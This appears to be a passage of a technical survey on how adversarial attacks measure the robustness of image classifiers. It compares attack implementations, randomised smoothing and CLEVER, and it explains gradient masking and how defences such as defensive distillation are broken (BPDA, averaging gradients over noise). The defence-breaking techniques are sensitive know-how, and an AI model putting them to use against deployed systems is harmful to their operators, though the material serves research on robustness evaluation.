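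A second attack can reveal a false disparity if it fails on different images. If the second attack found every nearest boundary in the table's example, keeping the smaller distance for each image would cut A's mean by 5% and B's by 17%. B's larger drop would show that the first attack did worse on B. Nanda and colleagues had the distances for this check, but they compared only the signs of the gaps. The high agreement between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner makes a false disparity less likely, but both attacks use the network's gradients and could miss the same boundaries.

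It is still unclear how much attack errors differ between groups in practice. The 2017 check against proven minima found large differences between images, but it used only ten images, too few to compare classes. The exact distances in UG100 would allow a direct test for digits and CIFAR-10 classes, though only on small networks.

The same problem affects attempts to remove robustness bias. Nanda and colleagues penalised the difference between groups during training, using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. If DeepFool overestimates the distance more for one group than for another, training that equalises the estimates would make the true distances unequal. In their tests, the penalty brought the groups' measured curves closer together and hardly changed accuracy, but in their slides they describe one result as "more equal, but less robust".

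### The lower bound from randomised smoothing

As with single images, attacks alone cannot prove that one group is closer to the decision boundary than another, because they give only upper bounds on the distance. A proof also needs a lower bound for the group that looks safer. Nanda and colleagues argued in an early version of their paper that upper bounds suit fairness audits better than lower bounds, because some change of that size certainly alters the prediction. That is a good reason to trust an attack as evidence that an image is vulnerable, but not as evidence that one group is more vulnerable than another.

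*Randomised smoothing* gives a lower bound for large networks, but for a modified model. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and predicts the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation s in every pixel and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that class, no change with an ℓ2 length below

s × z

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With s = 0.125, this certified radius is 0.16 for p = 90% and 0.29 for p = 99%. Since p comes from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

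The radius applies to the smoothed model, so it can be correct and still exceed the original network's minimal distance. Suppose the original network has a small misclassified region at distance 0.1, and 1% of the noisy copies land in it. An attack on the original network may find this region and correctly return 0.1. The smoothed model takes the majority class over the noisy copies, so the region doesn't change its prediction, and its radius is 0.29.

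The certified radius also has a maximum. The example command that Nanda and colleagues published uses s = 0.125 and 100,000 noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence. With these settings, the radius is only about 0.48 even if every copy gets the same class. The most robust images therefore all tie at that value, which shrinks the advantage of any group that has many of them.

The table shows how often smoothing and each attack gave a group's gap the same sign.

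| Dataset | Smoothing and DeepFool | Smoothing and Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace | 74% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 54% | 54% |

On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, smoothing and the attacks agree about half the time, as they would by chance. Those classes make up about two-thirds of all the groups, which brings the overall agreement down to roughly 60%. Nanda and colleagues rightly warn against relying on this comparison because smoothing changes the model. For the same reason, smoothing can't confirm the attacks' results for the original networks.

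*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (Dooley, 2022), a thesis proposal that repeats the study, also tests for group differences without measuring distances. It applies 15 kinds of simulated corruption, such as noise, to photographs and runs three commercial face detectors on more than five million of the resulting images. The detectors made more errors on older people, people with a masculine appearance and people with dark skin. An attack's failures cannot explain these differences because the test does not search for the nearest boundary, but detecting a face is a different task from predicting age.

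### Newer audits

Recent audits usually measure each group's accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget, which gives one point on the group's curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) gives results for several attacks on the same models. The table shows the results for one network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The last row is calculated from the published averages and relative spreads.

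| | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 57.1% | 31.7% | 29.4% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy on the worst classes | 30.0% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Spread between classes, relative to the average | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Spread in percentage points | 16.2 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 18.0 |

The disparity between groups is larger under stronger attacks when it is measured relative to the average. The spread in percentage points is almost the same under all four attacks, and the relative measure rises because the average falls. Depending on the measure, an auditor could therefore use the same data to report that the attack affects the disparity heavily or hardly at all.

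Two other papers tested whether the choice of attack changes which training method treats classes most equally. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), the proposed method had the smallest variance between CIFAR-10 classes under PGD, an attack labelled CW, and AutoAttack. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) also reports better worst-class accuracy for its own method under both PGD and CW. These comparisons support the ranking of the methods, but they don't show whether the order of the classes by vulnerability is the same under each attack.

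*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares classes without running an attack. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, which fits the finding in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* that cats and deer are the most vulnerable. Shah and colleagues score each correctly classified image by the gap between its two highest class probabilities, multiplied by 1.25, and call this a certified lower bound on the image's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. The score can't be such a bound for the network itself, because dividing all logits by a small number pushes it towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image without moving the decision boundary. Shah and colleagues choose that number to make the models' scores match their ordinary accuracy as closely as possible, so the score is better understood as a measure of confidence.

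*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) used only PGD to compare demographic groups, on models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without an attack, logistic regression predicted a high income for men 19.0 percentage points more often than for women. At the largest perturbation budget, the gap grew to 23.9 points. PGD failing to find the worst allowed change can't explain this increase, because a linear model's gradient has the same signs everywhere and ten steps were enough to reach that change. For a small neural network, the gap grew from 18.6 to 24.2 points, and a second attack would be a useful check on that result.

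## How code and computing budget change the measured distance

A second attack is a useful check only if its code works and it runs for long enough. Comparisons between attacks often use different code and different amounts of computation, so Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, a benchmark that runs attacks on the same models under the same limit on computation. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' original code. They published it in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

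### One limit for every attack

Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass through the model, which computes the logits, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Most attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step, so they can run for about 1,000 steps. Limiting steps instead of queries would favour attacks that do more computation per step.

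AttackBench also records the smallest successful change an attack finds, even if the code returns a different one. Many implementations return the result of the last step. In the earlier two-pixel trace of DDN, the third iteration succeeded at a distance of 2.178 and the fourth failed, so returning the last image would have lost the successful one. Someone who runs the same code directly may therefore get larger distances than AttackBench reports.

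Fixed-budget attacks need a search over the perturbation budget ε to find the smallest perturbation. In ℓ2, the search starts at ε = 1 and halves ε after each success or doubles it after each failure. After both outcomes have occurred, it switches to binary search. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues otherwise left almost all settings at their defaults.

They used five CIFAR-10 models with the whole test set, and four ImageNet models with 5,000 images. For ImageNet they dropped implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10, which left 9 of 42 in ℓ2. (They report 815 experiments, but their counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.)

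### The optimality score

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any implementation found. These distances give the best known robustness curve for the model. Let ε₀ be the largest of them, where this curve reaches zero, and let ρ be the model's accuracy without an attack. An attack's score on that model is

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve),

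with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ·ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly.

| Image | Best distance any attack found | Distance from this attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Here ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 1.0. The area under the best curve is 0.55, the mean of the best distances. The attack's area is 0.65, the mean of its own distances with the last one capped at 1.0. The score is (1 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.55), or 78%.

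On average, the attack's distances exceed the best known distances by 37.5%, not the 22% one might infer from the score. The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If we add a fifth image with a best distance of 5.0, and the attack finds exactly that distance, the score rises to 95% even though the distances for the other four are unchanged.

An attack's score can also fall when someone adds a better attack to the benchmark. In the four-image example, the score would drop from 78% to 74% if a new attack found an adversarial example at distance 0.1 for image 1. The best known distances are only upper bounds, so even an attack with a perfect score may overestimate the minimal distances.

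### Where Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool rank

The published ranking averages each implementation's scores over the models. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD tie for first place with a score of 92.9. In ℓ∞, a targeted version of Auto-PGD leads with 97.6, against 62.5 for Carlini-Wagner and 46.8 for DeepFool. The targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

The ℓ2 results for Carlini-Wagner are in the study's appendix. The table gives them by library, with DDN and DeepFool for comparison. The Carlini-Wagner averages use the scores on the five models.

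| Attack and library | No defence | Certified defence | Calibrated adversarial training | Gradient masking | Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
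| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

On the undefended model and the one in the last model column, three of the five Carlini-Wagner versions come within about three points of DDN. Much of DDN's lead comes from the certified and gradient-masking models. The choice of library matters more than the choice between these two attacks, since the best and worst Carlini-Wagner versions are 17 points apart on average, while the best is 11 points behind DDN.

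Some of the appendix figures can't be right as printed. On the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward query and no gradient queries, and it succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the model already misclassified. By the definition of optimality it should score 0, but the appendix lists 66.2. The success rates and the scores may come from different measurements. The Foolbox row for Carlini-Wagner is safer to rely on than most, because that version fooled each model on more than 99% of images.

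### One attack, several results

Libraries disagree most strikingly on Auto-PGD in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. The original code scores 90.9, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scores about 26. The ART version still fools the models on 98.8% of images, so its success rate barely indicates that its distances are far too long.

Cinà and colleagues traced the problem to restarts. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, compared with one in the original code. Restarts normally make an attack stronger at a given perturbation budget, but here they use up the queries needed to try smaller perturbation budgets.

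Suppose an image's minimal distance is 0.13, the search starts at ε = 1, and the attack always succeeds when success is possible. Ten runs of 200 queries each bring the measured distance down to 0.131. If every run used all five starts at 200 queries each, each run would take 1,000 queries, and the limit would allow only two runs, at ε = 1 and ε = 0.5. The measured distance would then be 0.5, almost four times the minimal distance.

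In the published scores, the ART version loses about 65 points in ℓ1, compared with about 21 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ∞. Restarts probably don't explain the whole difference, and something else in the ℓ1 code may also be at fault.

The default loss can matter just as much. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code, which uses cross-entropy, scores 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version, which uses the DLR loss, scores 95.9 and 97.0. The ranking table still lists the two versions together in ℓ2, as if they gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the original code does slightly better than AdvLib's in ℓ2, so testing it only on that dataset would not have revealed the problem.

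With a fixed query budget, extra backward passes leave an attack with fewer steps. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss needs only one backward pass, but ART computes the gradients of the loss's two logits separately. On the undefended model, ART's ℓ2 version of the attack made about 475 forward and 1,524 backward queries, while AdvLib's made 999 of each. ART's version therefore had less than half as many steps, and it scored 84.8, compared with 96.0 for AdvLib's.

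Rounding is another likely cause of differences. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, and the one labelled "NQ" apparently doesn't round pixels to 256 brightness levels. On the model with calibrated adversarial training, the NQ version scores 98.0 and the other 82.4. The lower score may be more realistic, because an unrounded change can stop working once the image is saved.

The Brendel & Bethge attack needs a misclassified image to start from, and it seems to have used up its queries searching for one. On the undefended model in ℓ2, Foolbox's version made an average of 634 forward queries and no backward queries. Its low scores are therefore a poor measure of how well it follows the decision boundary. It did this better than any other attack on many of the MNIST images in UG100.

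Cinà and colleagues also found bugs. The original Brendel & Bethge code crashes if any starting image is still classified correctly, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step. Users can see that a crash has occurred, so it is less dangerous for anyone ranking images by distance than an attack that runs normally but returns distances several times too long.

The study identified most of these causes by reading code and comparing defaults. It doesn't report changing one setting at a time to see whether the gap closed, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people should check an implementation before using it to evaluate a model.

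### Was the limit fair to Carlini-Wagner?

When Rony and colleagues ran the full Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it used about 36,000 gradients per image, roughly 36 times the AttackBench limit. Cinà and colleagues shortened both the search for the constant c and the optimisation to fit that limit.

Rony and colleagues also tested a much shorter run, with 100 steps and a single value of c, and tuned its settings for each dataset. The table compares its mean ℓ2 distance with those of the full attack and of DDN with 1,000 steps.

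| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, full run | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.986 | 0.469 | 0.362 |

Cutting the Carlini-Wagner run to 100 steps lengthens its distances by 14% on MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, and more than doubles them on ImageNet. AttackBench allows about ten times as many steps but does not retune the attack, so its limit probably still lengthened the distances somewhat. A longer run would narrow DDN's lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not remove it, because even the full run finds distances 4% and 30% longer than DDN's.

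A later comparison, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), also found that a long run does not guarantee that an attack will find a small perturbation. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner used about 83,000 gradients per image and reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.21, while the augmented-Lagrangian attack ALMA reached 0.10 with 100 gradients. On one robust MNIST model, Carlini-Wagner fooled the model on fewer than 5% of images with 90,000 gradients, while ALMA fooled it on every image.

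The limit probably hurts the ℓ∞ version much more. The original design cuts the threshold τ by 10% each round, so τ needs about 45 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.0092, the mean distance for CIFAR-10 in the 2016 results. That leaves only about 22 steps per round. An undefended model needs the most rounds because its distances are the shortest, and ART's version does score lowest there, at 42.3, compared with 81.1 on the adversarially trained model with extra data augmentation.

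Lack of time doesn't explain every bad result in ℓ∞. On the model with calibrated adversarial training, AdvLib's version fooled the model on every image and stopped after about 300 steps, well within the limit. But it scored only 0.6 out of 100, so almost all its adversarial examples were more than ε₀ from the original images.

An equal limit makes sense for someone choosing an attack to run on many thousands of images. It is less relevant to someone measuring a few hundred images, who has time to run the full attack. Rony and colleagues needed about half an hour to run it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images.

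### Why DeepFool does badly here

DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on the small CIFAR-10 networks in UG100, but in AttackBench it ranks near the bottom in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A larger query limit would not help, because DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes. On the undefended model in ℓ2, the original DeepFool code used about 28 queries per image and got the same score as Foolbox's version, which used 161.

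The next table compares DeepFool's ℓ2 distance with the smallest distance found by any other attack in the same test. The ResNet-50 rows are medians from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, and the other rows are means from Rony and colleagues.

| Network | Training | DeepFool | Best other attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | ordinary | 1.97 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, small | adversarial | 4.96 | 1.84 | 2.7 |
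| CIFAR-10, small | ordinary | 0.180 | 0.148 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | ordinary | 0.509 | 0.134 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | adversarial | 1.486 | 0.673 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | ordinary | 0.380 | 0.362 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

(The means leave out failures, and DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images for the ordinary MNIST network.)

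Tuning is one possible reason for the contrast with UG100, since Marro and Lombardi tuned their attacks by hand for months and AttackBench used defaults. But the network clearly matters, because Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool with the same limit of 100 iterations on both ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks and the ratio was 1.2 on one and 3.8 on the other.

Rony and colleagues remark that DeepFool seems to do worse on adversarially trained models. With adversarial training, the ratio rises on MNIST but falls on the larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so adversarial training doesn't explain the pattern either.

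Network size fits DeepFool's results better, though not perfectly. DeepFool does badly on the Wide ResNets and ResNet-50 but nearly matches DDN on Inception v3, which is also large. The architecture or the shape of the decision boundary may therefore matter more than size.

DeepFool also goes too far past the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank its perturbations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that most still fooled the network until they were about 10% shorter. That excess is larger than DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot, but much too small to explain a ratio of 3.8.

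DeepFool's larger error is in the direction of its change. The shortest change from an image to a smooth boundary is perpendicular to that boundary, if the pixel limits don't interfere. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's change and this perpendicular. It should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 on the small early network LeNet, 0.21 on a Wide ResNet and 0.14 on ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the change runs almost parallel to the boundary where it crosses.

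If the boundary were flat, the minimal distance would be DeepFool's distance times this cosine. DeepFool's distance would then be about 12% too long at a cosine of 0.89 and about seven times the minimal distance at 0.14. Real boundaries curve, so these figures are rough, but they show how a method that works well on a small network can fail on a larger one.

SuperDeepFool uses the same geometry to correct DeepFool's direction. After DeepFool reaches the boundary, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the change perpendicular to the boundary there, then runs DeepFool again from the new point. In the earlier two-pixel example, DeepFool reached a = 2.1 and b = 1.2, at a distance of 2.419 before the overshoot. The cosine of the angle between this change and the perpendicular is 0.80, so keeping the perpendicular part reduces the distance to 1.934, at a = 0.77 and b = 1.78, just short of the boundary.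 One more DeepFool step crosses the boundary at 2.015, within 0.5% of the minimal distance of 2.005.

The correction also works on real networks. On an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, it reduced the median distance from 0.26 to 0.09 and increased the number of gradients computed from 14 to 25.

Direction errors that differ between images can also reverse the images' order by measured distance. For example, with flat boundaries and cosines of 0.5 and 0.2, DeepFool could reverse two images whose minimal distances differ by a factor of up to 2.5. Neither Rony and colleagues nor Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report rank correlations between DeepFool and a more accurate attack, so it is unclear how often this happens. The same uncertainty applies to the group comparisons by Nanda and colleagues, who used Foolbox's DeepFool on ResNet50 and other deep networks.

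## Models whose gradients mislead the attacks

Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, PGD and most competing attacks follow the model's gradients, so a model with useless gradients can defeat all of them at once. This effect, called *gradient masking*, makes the model look robust under every one of these attacks, even if its decision boundary is as close to the inputs as before. An early case was defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test.

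### How defensive distillation stops an attack

Defensive distillation trains two networks with the same architecture. The first trains on ordinary labels, using a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T. Its output probabilities, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1", become the labels for the second network, which trains at the same temperature. The finished classifier is the second network with T set back to 1.

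Training divides the logits by T, so the second network learns to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that with T = 100, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

With two classes and a margin m, the gradient of cross-entropy for the correct class is the gradient of the margin multiplied by

1/(1 + eᵐ).

For a margin of 2 this factor is 0.12. If distillation raises the margin to 200, the factor is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

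A loss on the logits avoids the problem of zero gradients. Suppose the logit margin was 2 − δ before distillation and is 200 − 100δ afterwards. Both reach zero at δ = 2, so the boundary hasn't moved, but the slope is now 100 times steeper. The smallest constant c that works in the Carlini-Wagner attack falls from 4 to 0.04, which the attack's binary search can still find.

### Success rates and distances before and after

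Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first broke the defense in July 2016, shortly before the Carlini-Wagner attack. It used a modified version of JSMA, which alters pixels two at a time. The original JSMA succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network. The modified version divided the logits by T before the softmax, scored pixels by a slightly different formula and changed one pixel at a time. It succeeded on 96.4% of attempts, altering 36 pixels on average.

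The same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign attack. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T does not restore that attack, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

Their own attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the mean distances for a randomly chosen target class.

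| Norm | MNIST: ordinary | MNIST: distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no correlation between temperature and mean ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ2 distance rose by 82% and the ℓ∞ distance by 77%. Either the boundary moved away or the attack did worse on the distilled network, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

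Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. With the attack's confidence setting raised to κ = 40, the examples fooled the distilled network almost every time. A setting of κ = 20 was enough when both networks were ordinary.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

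*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%. The paper also describes three ways a defence can spoil gradients and how an attack can get around each.

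*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by rounding normally on the forward pass but computing the gradient as if the rounding had returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

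*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that add randomness to the image or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradients from many draws, a method Athalye and colleagues call *Expectation over Transformation*.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* often come from defences that process the image in a long loop before classifying it. An attack can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, which lets it skip the loop. Gradients also vanish in a distilled network, but there the cause is a saturated softmax.

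*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. This matters for ranking images because, on a distilled network, the gradient rounds to zero first for the images with the most confident predictions. An attack on the probabilities would therefore fail on those images first, even if they were close to the decision boundary.

### Symptoms of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

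- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack that can't see the model's gradients does better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

In all five, an attack does worse than it should, given what a weaker or more restricted search achieves or how much the attack may change the input. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound.

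*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample using parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside the network and showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation in its inventors' tests. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that sorted images into 100 ImageNet classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy under ordinary PGD rose from 50.9% to 60.6%. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, which showed that the noise had made the network less robust.

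### The dispute over CLEVER

If masking can fool every gradient attack, a measure of robustness that needs no attack would be valuable. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed one, called CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It uses how steeply the margin can change near the image to estimate a lower bound on the minimal distance.

If the margin is 6 and never falls by more than 3 per unit of change anywhere nearby, no change smaller than 6/3 = 2 can alter the prediction. The steepest slope is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring the dual norm of the margin's gradient at random points in a ball around the image. The original experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points, kept the largest value from each batch, and fitted a distribution with a finite upper limit to these 500 values. CLEVER uses the estimated limit as the steepest slope. If the sampling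 misses the steep places and gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 3, the score is 4, twice the real bound.

Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* how a network could cause this error. He put a staircase function, which rounds every pixel to one of about 255 levels, in front of an undefended network. The rounding barely changes the network's predictions, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER measures a flat function and gives a very high score.

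The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Random points will almost certainly miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. But with 784 pixels and 512,000 sampled points, some pixel would probably land on a ramp unless ramps covered less than about one part in 400 million of each step. A point that landed on a ramp would give an enormous slope and a score near zero.

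Goodfellow's broader objection, which applies even without the staircase, is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Rounding inside a computer can accidentally flatten a network's gradients, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it, and that sampling many points helps it escape small flat areas around the image. They also said that CLEVER is meant for designers who know their own network and can use BPDA to handle a staircase function. They tested CLEVER with BPDA on a DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images, either reducing colours to 3 bits per channel or compressing the images as JPEGs. The average scores fell by 19% to 28%, so neither form of masking made the network look more robust.

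The reply addresses masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case; he was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed. The original CLEVER results support his concern. On an MNIST network with capped activations, the average ℓ2 score for the least likely class was 3.31, but Carlini-Wagner found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.35. The average score was therefore at least 41% too high as a lower bound. On Inception v3, the score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class.

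### The Boundary Attack

An attack that never uses gradients is a more direct check. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class. (The later Brendel & Bethge attack does use gradients.)

The untargeted version starts from random pixels that the model already puts in a different class from the original image. It then repeats two moves:

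1. Take a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the original image.
2. If the new image is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original, and keep the result if it is misclassified too.

Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward steps when too many fail, and stops when the inward steps are close to zero length.

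The table gives each attack's median squared ℓ2 distance, divided by the number of pixel values. The last three columns are ImageNet networks.

| Attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁸) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁸) | Inception v3 (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 19 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 57 | 22 | 7.6 |
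| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 29 | 10 | 6.5 |

The Boundary Attack has the smallest median on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest everywhere else. These medians are of squared distances, which exaggerates the gaps. In ordinary ℓ2 distance, its median is 28% above Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and 12% to 24% above DeepFool's on the ImageNet networks. A search that uses no gradients reaches about the same distances as the better gradient attacks, which is good evidence that gradient masking was not inflating their results on these undefended networks. It doesn't prove that any of the distances are minimal. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it ended in two different places at similar distances.

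The check takes a lot of computation. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini-Wagner and 44 passes in total for DeepFool.

Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on distilled networks. The median squared distance rose from 3.6 to 4.2 (× 10⁻³) on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 (× 10⁻⁶) on CIFAR-10. They call the distances fairly similar, but the unsquared distances rose by 8% and 52%. The CIFAR-10 increase also appears in this attack, which masking can't affect, so distillation probably did move the boundary somewhat farther away there, though far less than a success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

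### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A similar question arises for the image classifiers that Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained by trial and error in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. The network picks a class and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct. Half the time it samples the class from its own probabilities, and the other half it picks uniformly at random. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training.

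The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network under several attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2, budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square (random search) | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network, ℓ2, budget 7 | 5.8% | 8.3% |

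Only ℓ2 PGD shows a large difference between the two networks. Zou and colleagues attribute it to the new network's smaller and less stable gradients. During the attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1 on the new network and 0.6 on the ordinary one. The cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2, compared with 0.8, so PGD kept partly reversing direction on the new network.

Smaller gradients alone don't mean that the boundary is farther away, because the margin may have shrunk by the same factor. They also shouldn't shorten PGD's steps, because the ℓ2 version rescales every gradient to length 1. The unstable direction is a more plausible cause, and it could also mean that the fixed step length of 0.3 was too long for this network.

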